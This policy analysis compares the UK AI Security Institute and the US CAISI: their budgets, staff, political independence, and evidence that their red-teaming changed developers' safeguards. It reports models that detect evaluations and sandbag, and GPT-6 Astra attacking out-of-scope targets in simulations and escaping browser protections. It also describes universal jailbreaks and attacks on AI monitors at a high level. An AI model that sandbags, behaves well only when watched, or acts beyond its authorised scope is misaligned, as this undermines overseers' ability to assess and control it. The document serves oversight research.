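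The gap is smaller if one includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. In July 2024 the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced that the fund would provide another $10 million for the American institute (GSA (2024)). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, spreads this money over two years and so puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much.

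The centre also has to fund a wide range of work. The 2026 budget deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Since March 2026 the centre has also been helping GSA, the government's purchasing agency, choose benchmarks and test models in real federal work. GSA expects this to produce checklists for other agencies.

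UK AISI's budget has grown well beyond the £100 million until 2030 that Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024, but it is now due to stay flat at £60 million a year, which DSIT says is meant to "maintain current operations". With inflation of 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices, so the institute would have to test more capable models with slightly less money in real terms.

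### Hiring and keeping specialists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, according to Transformer, and almost six times the funding. That gives it nearly twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing, contractors and outside research. AISI lists more than £15 million in grant funding among its resources.

The US centre is small, but Transformer reported that many people considered its technical staff among the best in Washington. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. But the centre has struggled to keep people. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that two directors left within three months in 2026, and the Associated Press mentions other departures. According to Reuters, which cited The Information,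 the three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to two officials there. They could still contribute to the centre's work, but a small team has few people to take over their other duties.

Pay is part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that skilled evaluators could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service. This could bring in people with recent experience at a developer, but the centre would have to keep replacing them, and it would lose knowledge of how earlier models behaved each time one left.

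### Computing power, access and secrets

Computing costs are significant for the US centre but much less so for UK AISI. UK AISI's cyber tests of GPT-5.5 give a rough idea of the scale. Five attempts at each of 21 expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 5.25 billion tokens. Ten attempts at the simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens each, could use another billion. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the total would be $62,500. Forty such rounds would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of the US centre's annual appropriation but only about 3% of UK AISI's budget. The actual cost could be lower, because a model may not use its full allowance and a developer may not charge for access.

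To test a model with public weights, an institute has to find the hardware to run it. Britain has put public money into such hardware. DSIT reports that the Isambard-AI supercomputer opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, but DSIT does not specify in its budget plan how much computing UK AISI receives. In the United States, the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which is one reason some members of Congress have considered moving the centre there, according to Transformer.

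The institutes get access to unreleased models through the agreements described earlier. UK AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind also covers shared data and joint research on monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Beaumont, then the institute's director, reported that tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse exposed dozens of vulnerabilities.

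Such discoveries are better evidence of capacity than a count of models tested. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the US centre, because its findings may have been classified or the developers may have left them out. Still, of the two, only UK AISI has publicly met the standard of telling the developers of these models something important that they had not told it.

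Both institutes can get help from intelligence and security agencies. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. The US centre can bring in evaluators from other agencies and test in classified environments. But the June 2026 executive order put other agencies in charge of the classified cyber benchmark, so some of the government's most sensitive testing takes place outside the centre.

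### DualChem, a government test built by a company

The US centre makes up for its small staff partly by working with companies. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. DualChem measures how well models answer chemistry questions that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

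The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Scale then built the test and ran it on about 30 frontier models. Experts selected 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government had to interpret the results and make any policy decisions.

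Models typically answered about half of DualChem's 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The 95% margin of error on a score of 67% is roughly four percentage points, assuming one independent answer to each question. The margins on UK AISI's expert cyber tasks were as wide as 20 points. DualChem can therefore distinguish two models' scores more precisely, although answering a question takes far less work than carrying out a cyber-attack.

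The score does not measure how much danger a model adds, because a model might score 67% by giving correct answers that a novice could find in a textbook or could not use in a laboratory. Scale wants to study "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what that person already knows. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not.

DualChem's results on safeguards are more revealing. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's harmful uses were, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. Chemists have good reasons to ask such questions, so answering is not in itself a failure. But Scale's researchers did not find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, which one would expect from a well-designed safeguard.

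Scale's contract with the centre is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so the centre could get a specialised test without paying Scale to build it. DualChem appeared 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025. Scale also has a business interest in the outcome. Fenkell said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government wanted.

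The centre still needs its own chemists to judge whether the questions are realistic and what a score means. This is the one part of the work that Scale says only the government can do. It is also the part the public is least likely to see, because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

### Inspect, a public tool that others use

UK AISI supplies testing software to companies and other governments. Its main tool, Inspect, organises an evaluation into tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them and a way to score the results. A university can write new tasks and reuse the rest, or run the same tasks on models from several developers. Inspect also records each attempt, so staff can check how the model reached its answer.

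The institute has released related tools for particular problems. InspectSandbox helps testers keep a model's actions inside an isolated environment, and InspectCyber is for cyber evaluations. ControlArena tests ways to stop an AI agent from doing damage if it acts against its operator's wishes. Governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, according to Beaumont.

Publishing software costs little compared with building it, and it gives UK AISI influence over how others test models. But a fault in a widely used tool can affect many supposedly independent results. Inspect also cannot supply the difficult questions, access to unreleased models or experts that a user needs to judge a frontier model.

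UK AISI also gets outside help. It worked with the company Grey Swan on an exercise in which testers attacked AI agents and, by Beaumont's count, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. The number of separate flaws may be smaller, because many successful attacks can exploit the same weakness.

### Tests that models outgrow

A good test becomes less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) reported that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks were no longer informative. It found that harder tasks still separated the models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the tasks that might matter most to real-world risk.

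They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its common form, the information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model answers correctly. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information as one it gets right half the time, if the questions otherwise separate strong models from weak ones equally well.

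The best models still miss a third of DualChem's questions, so it can measure further progress. UK AISI's expert cyber tasks can measure less, because GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of them at least once. Institutes have to keep writing harder tasks, which takes experts' time and becomes more difficult as models approach the experts' level.

Scale kept DualChem's data private so that developers could not train models on the questions, even by accident. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation platform that also grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secrecy makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Publishing the software while keeping the questions secret is a reasonable compromise.

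AI agents are also hard to test because a correct final result can hide a dangerous mistake along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious error in the process. He said there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. UK AISI has developed methods for analysing the full record of an agent's steps, but this takes much more work than checking the outcome.

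### Models that recognise a test

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost uses UK AISI as one of six case studies and argues that disclosure is no longer an adequate remedy when a system can game its own evaluation, even with full access to the model's weights and training records.

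Reassuring test results are harder to interpret than alarming ones. A model that breaks into a test network by the intended route has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a model might follow the rules only while it believes it is being watched.

UK AISI has experimented with ways to detect sandbagging. Testers can also make tasks more realistic, or compare a model's behaviour with and without clues that it is being tested. With access to the weights, they can briefly retrain the model on similar tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears. This access gives testers more ways to investigate sandbagging, though Rost is right that it does not solve the problem. None of these methods can yet prove that a model has shown everything it can do.

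### What more money would buy

More money would most clearly help the US centre hire specialists, buy computing power and replace outdated test questions. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, told Kratsios that it would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. At $20 million, the centre would still have only a quarter of UK AISI's annual funding.

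Extra funding would only partly relieve the shortage of time before a release. A larger team could test biological, chemical and cyber risks in parallel, but testers must still find a weakness before the developer can repair it, then wait for the repair before checking it. A trial with novices may also take weeks however many staff the institute has, and a bigger budget cannot make a model available for testing earlier.

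Money could pay for research on sandbagging, but the research might not succeed. It would not give anyone the right to test a model, and security clearances would still take time. It also would not turn the NIST consortium into a testing body, because membership would still not include access to unreleased models.

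## How independent is each, of industry and of politics?

Six developers pay for and run the Frontier Model Forum, so it has almost no independence from industry. The US centre depends much less on developers, but in 2026 the administration replaced its director within days, told it to stop publishing assessments, and planned to have its senior staff report to the White House.

A developer can pressure an oversight body by withholding money or access to its models, and a government can do so by changing the body's leaders, budget or instructions. A body protected from one kind of pressure may still be exposed to the other.

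### Who pays for the consortia, and who runs them

If the Frontier Model Forum criticised a member by name, it would be criticising a company with a seat on its own board. The other directors work for competitors and might welcome the criticism, but they would know that their own company could be criticised next. There appears to be no public case of the Forum criticising or expelling a member.

The Forum's membership criteria give it grounds to expel a company, but all six companies may have met them, leaving it no reason to expel any. Outsiders have little besides the companies' own policies to judge whether they did.

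Partnership on AI's mixed funding and board make it less dependent on any one group. But companies could still block a position that threatened their business, which is partly why Access Now resigned in 2020. The partnership is not known to have expelled a company.

The NIST consortium is more independent of industry than its membership suggests. Member companies do not pay for NIST's staff, so if a company left, NIST would lose that company's expertise but none of its own budget. NIST also sets the programme. However, its published warning that it may take action against members covers unauthorised statements about the consortium, not unsafe models.

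### What institutes owe to developers

Government institutes do not need developers' money, but they rely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. An institute that embarrasses a company may therefore worry about getting its next model. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

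There is some evidence that UK AISI can remain independent under this pressure. After it broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's later GPT-5.6, as Transformer reported. The institute therefore kept its access after delivering an unwelcome finding, which is what the independence test requires. But this is only one company, and others might be less tolerant, particularly if a finding threatened to delay a launch.

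Developers also influence what the public learns. In the summer of 2026, after the US government lifted export controls on Anthropic's new models, the company said that researchers from the US centre had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Its account may be accurate, but the centre had been instructed not to publish its assessments, so readers could not see what its staff had tested or what reservations they had.

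Staff who move between developers and government create another risk. An evaluator who recently worked at a developer knows how its models are built, but may still own shares in it or have close friends there. Selling the shares removes the financial conflict but doesn't affect the friendships. The "tours of duty" that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has proposed could also create a conflict, because evaluators who expect to return to industry in two years have a reason not to offend future employers. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company whose models they had tested would help, though it would also make recruitment harder.

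The US centre's mandate also brings it close to industry, since NIST has it oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of the American technologies it tests. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer identifies this as a possible conflict with safety and one reason some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre elsewhere.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This could mean that the company values expert testing, that it prefers a voluntary tester to a regulator, or both.

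### The US centre's year, from April to November 2026

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, then replaced him almost at once. The department said it had "decided to move in a different direction" while he was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, citing the Washington Post, reports instead that officials pushed Burns out after four days because the White House was concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

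Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over the military's use of its models, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. A concern about conflicts of interest would also have applied to Burns's time at OpenAI, but the reports mention that only as background. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. If the Post's account is right, the objection was to Burns's having worked at Anthropic in particular, and a political dispute decided who would lead the government's testers.

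Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him. Around the same time, according to a later report relayed by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. White House involvement may therefore have begun months before the plan to move staff became public in October.

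In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

The instruction to stop publishing became public on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The centre could continue testing and sharing results within government.

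Congress had objected by 26 June, earlier than the Associated Press's reference to August suggests. That day, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the National Security Agency's (NSA) role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

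Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. The administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* described Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year.

On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the leadership changes, the removal of the web page and the block on assessment reports. His letter also pointed to the administration's own AI Action Plan, which had directed the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Yet the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer included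 such findings.

Fear of helping attackers cannot explain that omission, because knowing that a chatbot avoids questions about Tiananmen Square does not help anyone break into a power company. There may be a mundane explanation, such as a staff shortage, but the administration has not given one publicly.

Three senior officials from the centre were to move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report on 12 October. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts describe a shift towards White House oversight, but it is unclear how much of the plan the administration has carried out.

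### What the centre still publishes

The centre released assessments of two Chinese models after the June instruction and has since issued guidance on testing and security, so the Associated Press's statement that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad.

CAISI (2026), as the centre was then called, judged in an assessment completed on 8 July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable model with public weights when it was released in June. It rated the model's overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. An administration that wants American dominance in AI may not have welcomed this finding. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model.

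The centre does not appear to have published an assessment of a named model since then. In late November, the news section of its website still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment.

The centre's newer publications are about methods. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on AI agents from NIST, NSA and CISA, encourages developers to share information about incidents publicly. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its user. These documents can improve other people's tests, but they do not report how any American model performed.

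The chemistry benchmark DualChem fits the same pattern. Scale AI, the centre's partner on the project, could publicise the joint results by giving them to FedScoop, while the centre published no assessments of its own.

The June instruction may have changed less for American models than the headlines implied, because the public had already learned more from the centre about Chinese models than about the American ones that most of its agreements covered. The centre and UK AISI had reported on joint tests of American models in 2024, but the centre's best-known assessments from 2025 and early 2026 were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

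### The case for being close to the White House

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre did seem to lack prominence over the summer. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had tested one of them only days earlier, but its work seems to have had little effect on the decision. The centre also did not take part in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department did.

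The officials who did have influence disagreed among themselves. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while White House chief of staff Susie Wiles became involved in a subject she had not usually handled. Officials caught up in such arguments could easily overlook the findings of a testing centre in another department. If the centre's staff reported to Kratsios and Cairncross, their findings might at least reach people who could act on them.

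The argument about money is more speculative. Kratsios has told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources, so he might well argue for them, but its annual allocation was unchanged in November.

Cairncross is an awkward choice of supervisor because he was reportedly among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that treating model safety as a national-security matter favours secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

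The UK AI Security Institute shows that an institute can have political influence and still publish results on named models. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute a direct route to the head of government. In July 2026, the institute published a report on the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Leung's two roles could conflict if the institute found something embarrassing to the government.

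### Britain's turn from safety to security

UK AISI has still had to follow its ministers. When Peter Kyle changed its name in February 2025, he also narrowed its remit to serious risks with security implications. This was a defensible use of a limited budget, and it kept the institute out of arguments about what chatbots should be allowed to say. But researchers interested in AI's wider effects on society had less reason to expect the institute's support.

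Because UK AISI has no statute, a minister can make such a change without winning a vote in Parliament. Members of Parliament can question the minister, and a select committee can hold an inquiry. A future minister could widen the remit again just as easily, or stop the institute from publishing.

The British institute is more secure in practice for two reasons. The government has planned the institute's budget through 2029/30, whereas the American centre depends on annual appropriations. The institute also has a long public record, so people would notice if it suddenly stopped reporting on new models. Neither is a legal protection, and neither has been tested by a government that strongly wanted to suppress a finding.

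### The NIST consortium is exposed too

A consortium run by a government agency shares many of an institute's political weaknesses. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from its consortium's name and said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", according to MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members*. NIST summarised the group's focus as "AI innovation and adoption". There is no sign that members voted on the change.

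Since July, Raman has been both director of NIST, which runs the consortium, and acting head of the centre. He could protect both bodies from political pressure, but a change of NIST director could also affect both. NIST adopts the administration's vocabulary quickly. Its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the president's preferred term, and NIST last modified the page on 30 September 2026, about a day after the president signed the order on the new wording.

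Safety work can continue after a change in political direction. ExecutiveGov reported that the consortium's Task Group 8, which commented on the October guidance, works on monitoring and containing AI agents. This work would also have suited the old AI Safety Institute Consortium.

Even the Frontier Model Forum is only partly independent of politics. No minister can rename it or dismiss its director, but the US government can do its members serious harm, as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the export controls on Anthropic's models show. Companies that fear similar treatment may not want the Forum to criticise the administration.

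### What each remedy would protect

Four possible reforms would deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Risk it mainly addresses | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A minister closes or redirects an institute without a vote | Cuts to its staff or budget |
| Fixed term for the director | Officials dismiss a director over a finding or a former employer | Pressure on other staff |
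| Duty to publish | Officials or developers suppress a finding | Officials choose not to test a sensitive subject |
| Mixed funding | One payer threatens to leave | Developers still control access to their models |

Both parties in Congress have shown interest in a statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the US centre into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. In August, five Democratic senators asked for a public, durable legal framework for evaluating frontier models, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported. They worried that sudden, unexplained restrictions on models could drive customers to Chinese products.

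A statute may give an agency little protection. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by law in 2018. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has since cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and it has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. A law for the US centre would need to protect its work as well as its existence.

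A fixed term would make a director's early removal more conspicuous. It would protect the director much more if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. The FBI director's ten-year term did not prevent President Trump from dismissing James Comey in 2017, less than four years into Comey's term. A fixed term would not have kept Fall in his job if he left by choice.

A duty to publish would be the best safeguard against suppression because it would bind both the government and the developer. An institute could be required to release a summary soon after a model's launch and put dangerous details in a classified annex. The five senators asked for their own reply in this form. The developer could check the summary for trade secrets but not veto its conclusions.

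Existing disclosure law has not been enough. In November the administration declined to give a nonprofit key documents about its testing framework despite an earlier agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A duty to publish therefore needs a fixed deadline and an enforcer outside the administration. But while testing is voluntary, a company that expects publicity may refuse to supply the version of its model with fewer safeguards.

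Rost sets three conditions for holding those who build or use AI accountable: others must be able to observe their conduct, require them to justify it and impose consequences. The same conditions can be used to judge the overseers. Khanna and Budd could ask for justifications, but a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel an answer. A duty to publish would let others observe the overseers' conduct. A statute could meet the other two conditions by requiring officials to explain a suppressed report to a committee and letting a court order its release.

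Mixed funding is most useful for consortia. If the Forum's six members paid equal shares, it would lose about 17% of its member income if one left. Foundation grants or fees from many smaller companies would reduce that share, but the Forum would have to give the new funders board seats if it wanted them to influence what it publishes. For a government institute, money from developers would create a new conflict of interest, so a public budget that covers more years would be safer.

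In July, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, instead proposed an independent body led by industry. Such a body would be harder for a president to redirect, but like the Forum, it would lack independence from the companies unless people outside them controlled its money and appointments.

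## Have government institutes changed what developers do?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported changing their safeguards after government testers broke them. In the fastest documented case, OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day of the US centre's report. There is much less evidence that institutes have changed when or how developers release models, and only indirect evidence that they have reduced harm.

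### A ladder of evidence

Each claim in the table is harder to support than the one above it, because an institute's test may find no flaws, and a developer may not fix a flaw it is told about.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Best-documented case |
|---|---|---|
| An institute ran a test | A statement naming the model and the tester | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 |
| It found a flaw | An account of the flaw, or of the effort needed to find it | UK AISI's success in breaking every system whose safeguards it tested |
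| The developer fixed the flaw | A dated repair, ideally with a retest by the finder | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, fixed within one business day in 2025 |
| The developer altered a release | A changed date, feature or limit on access, and the reason for it | Limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, which followed OpenAI's own investigation |
| Harm fell | Fewer or milder incidents than would otherwise have happened | Indirect: experts now need longer to break some safeguards |

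For many of the US centre's evaluations, outsiders know only that a test took place. The centre may have found serious flaws through those tests, and the developers may have fixed them, without either announcing it.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The strongest case concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the US centre had early access to it and later attacked the released version as part of a July 2025 collaboration.

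The centre's staff found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. The staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

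This account identifies the product and who found the flaws, and it gives a success rate and a time to repair, but it does not mention a retest by the centre. People were already using the product, so the centre's work shortened their exposure to the flaws but did not prevent it. OpenAI did not report whether anyone else had exploited the flaws first.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was broader and lasted longer. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again.

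UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers, the models that check for harmful content. It also fixed settings that had let harmful material pass without triggering a check. OpenAI did not say how many of the flaws it repaired or how long each repair took, so the one-day figure applies only to the two flaws that the US centre found.

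According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of testing. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on the same day, 12 September 2025. The company says it gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested these filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued to find weaknesses afterwards.

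Anthropic lists five examples of what the testers found. It patched one, improved its detection or filtering after two others, and was still using another to improve its safeguards when it published the account. The remaining one, a universal jailbreak, led Anthropic to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to resist a whole class of similar attacks.

That redesign is probably the most important change either company described. A redesign takes more work than a patch, which may stop only one attack, but it can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. However, Anthropic did not say when it made the repairs or how many flaws there were. It credited most of the discoveries to "government red-teamers", so readers cannot tell which institute made them.

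The two accounts describe what the agreements were supposed to produce. When the US institute signed its first agreements with the two companies in 2024, NIST said it planned to work closely with the British institute in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

### Every system broken, but some more slowly

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The forbidden answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The report covers more than 30 systems but does not say how many had their safeguards tested.

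UK AISI measured how long an expert needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This is good evidence that a developer can make a safeguard much harder to break. It is weaker evidence of progress across the industry, because it compares only two systems and UK AISI did not name them. If different companies made them, the gap may partly reflect how much each company spent on protection. UK AISI found similarly large differences even between recent models, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some of them.

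UK AISI attributes the gains mainly to the developers. It cites safety training, extra monitoring and greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks, and concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on the effort a company puts into it. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In one public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

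The institutes' tests are part of the effort to find and repair jailbreaks, so the institutes may deserve some credit for the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours. The rise cannot show how much, because it combines the effects of every change the developers made.

Expert time may also become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes a human expert a full day to break offers less protection if an attacker can automate the search.

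### Released with an adverse finding

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 even though UK AISI had found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). These actions included trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. No real systems were at risk because the targets were simulated.

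When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. Clearer instructions therefore seem to prevent most of this behaviour, although customers may not think to give them. Astra also often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated. UK AISI did not know how much this affected Astra's actions, so the 12% figure may not predict what it would do on a real network.

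OpenAI's own tests of Astra gave more favourable results than UK AISI's. In one test, OpenAI planted a target that the model was not allowed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than previous OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, so both results could be right. Without the institute, the public might have seen only OpenAI's more reassuring result.

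OpenAI deserves credit for including UK AISI's result in the system card. But when presenting the result, the company did not report changing the model, its safeguards or the launch date in response. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short statement that many readers will have seen instead of the full card, does not mention the result or name any institute.

Astra did launch with a safeguard aimed at this sort of behaviour, a monitoring system that reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The system can stop a conversation in some products. OpenAI based it on one it already used internally, and said that using Astra inside the company had shaped it. UK AISI may have influenced monitoring in other ways, since in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. No public statement links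 that work to Astra's monitor.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 after UK AISI had broken its safeguards, without the institute's confirmation that the repairs worked.

Neither launch proves that OpenAI ignored the institute. UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system on which it tested them, so a rule against releasing any breakable model would have blocked all of those systems. Developers instead have to decide how hard a model's safeguards must be to break before they release it.

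### Has an institute changed a release?

In a broad sense, fixing a safeguard before launch changes a release, because the public receives a different product. Anthropic's account implies that it made some of its classifier repairs before launch. If so, they changed at least the releases of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Delaying a model or restricting who can use it is a more drastic step, and neither of the September 2025 accounts mentions either.

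OpenAI restricted access to a version of Astra, but it attributes the decision that led to the restriction to its own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It then initially limited the more permissive version for security work to a small set of organisations.

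An institute could affect a release in the same way, by showing a developer that a model had crossed a threshold in the developer's own safety framework. The developer might never disclose this, so private warnings may have changed more releases than is publicly known.

The US government has itself restricted access to models, but it is hard to tell how much the US centre contributed. The centre's testing seems to have had little influence on the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models. Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a commentator's blog post, claims that the government also helped write the access programme for the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. That claim needs confirmation, and even if it is correct, officials may have acted without using the centre's results.

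### Less harm, or harm elsewhere?

A stronger safeguard reduces harm only if someone would otherwise have misused the model successfully. UK AISI's measurements cover only how long it takes to get a forbidden answer, which UK AISI warns may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

An attacker who fails against one model can also try another. Models with public weights are the obvious choice because a user can cheaply remove their trained refusals and switch off any extra monitoring. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Fixing a closed model may therefore only delay some kinds of misuse by months rather than prevent them.

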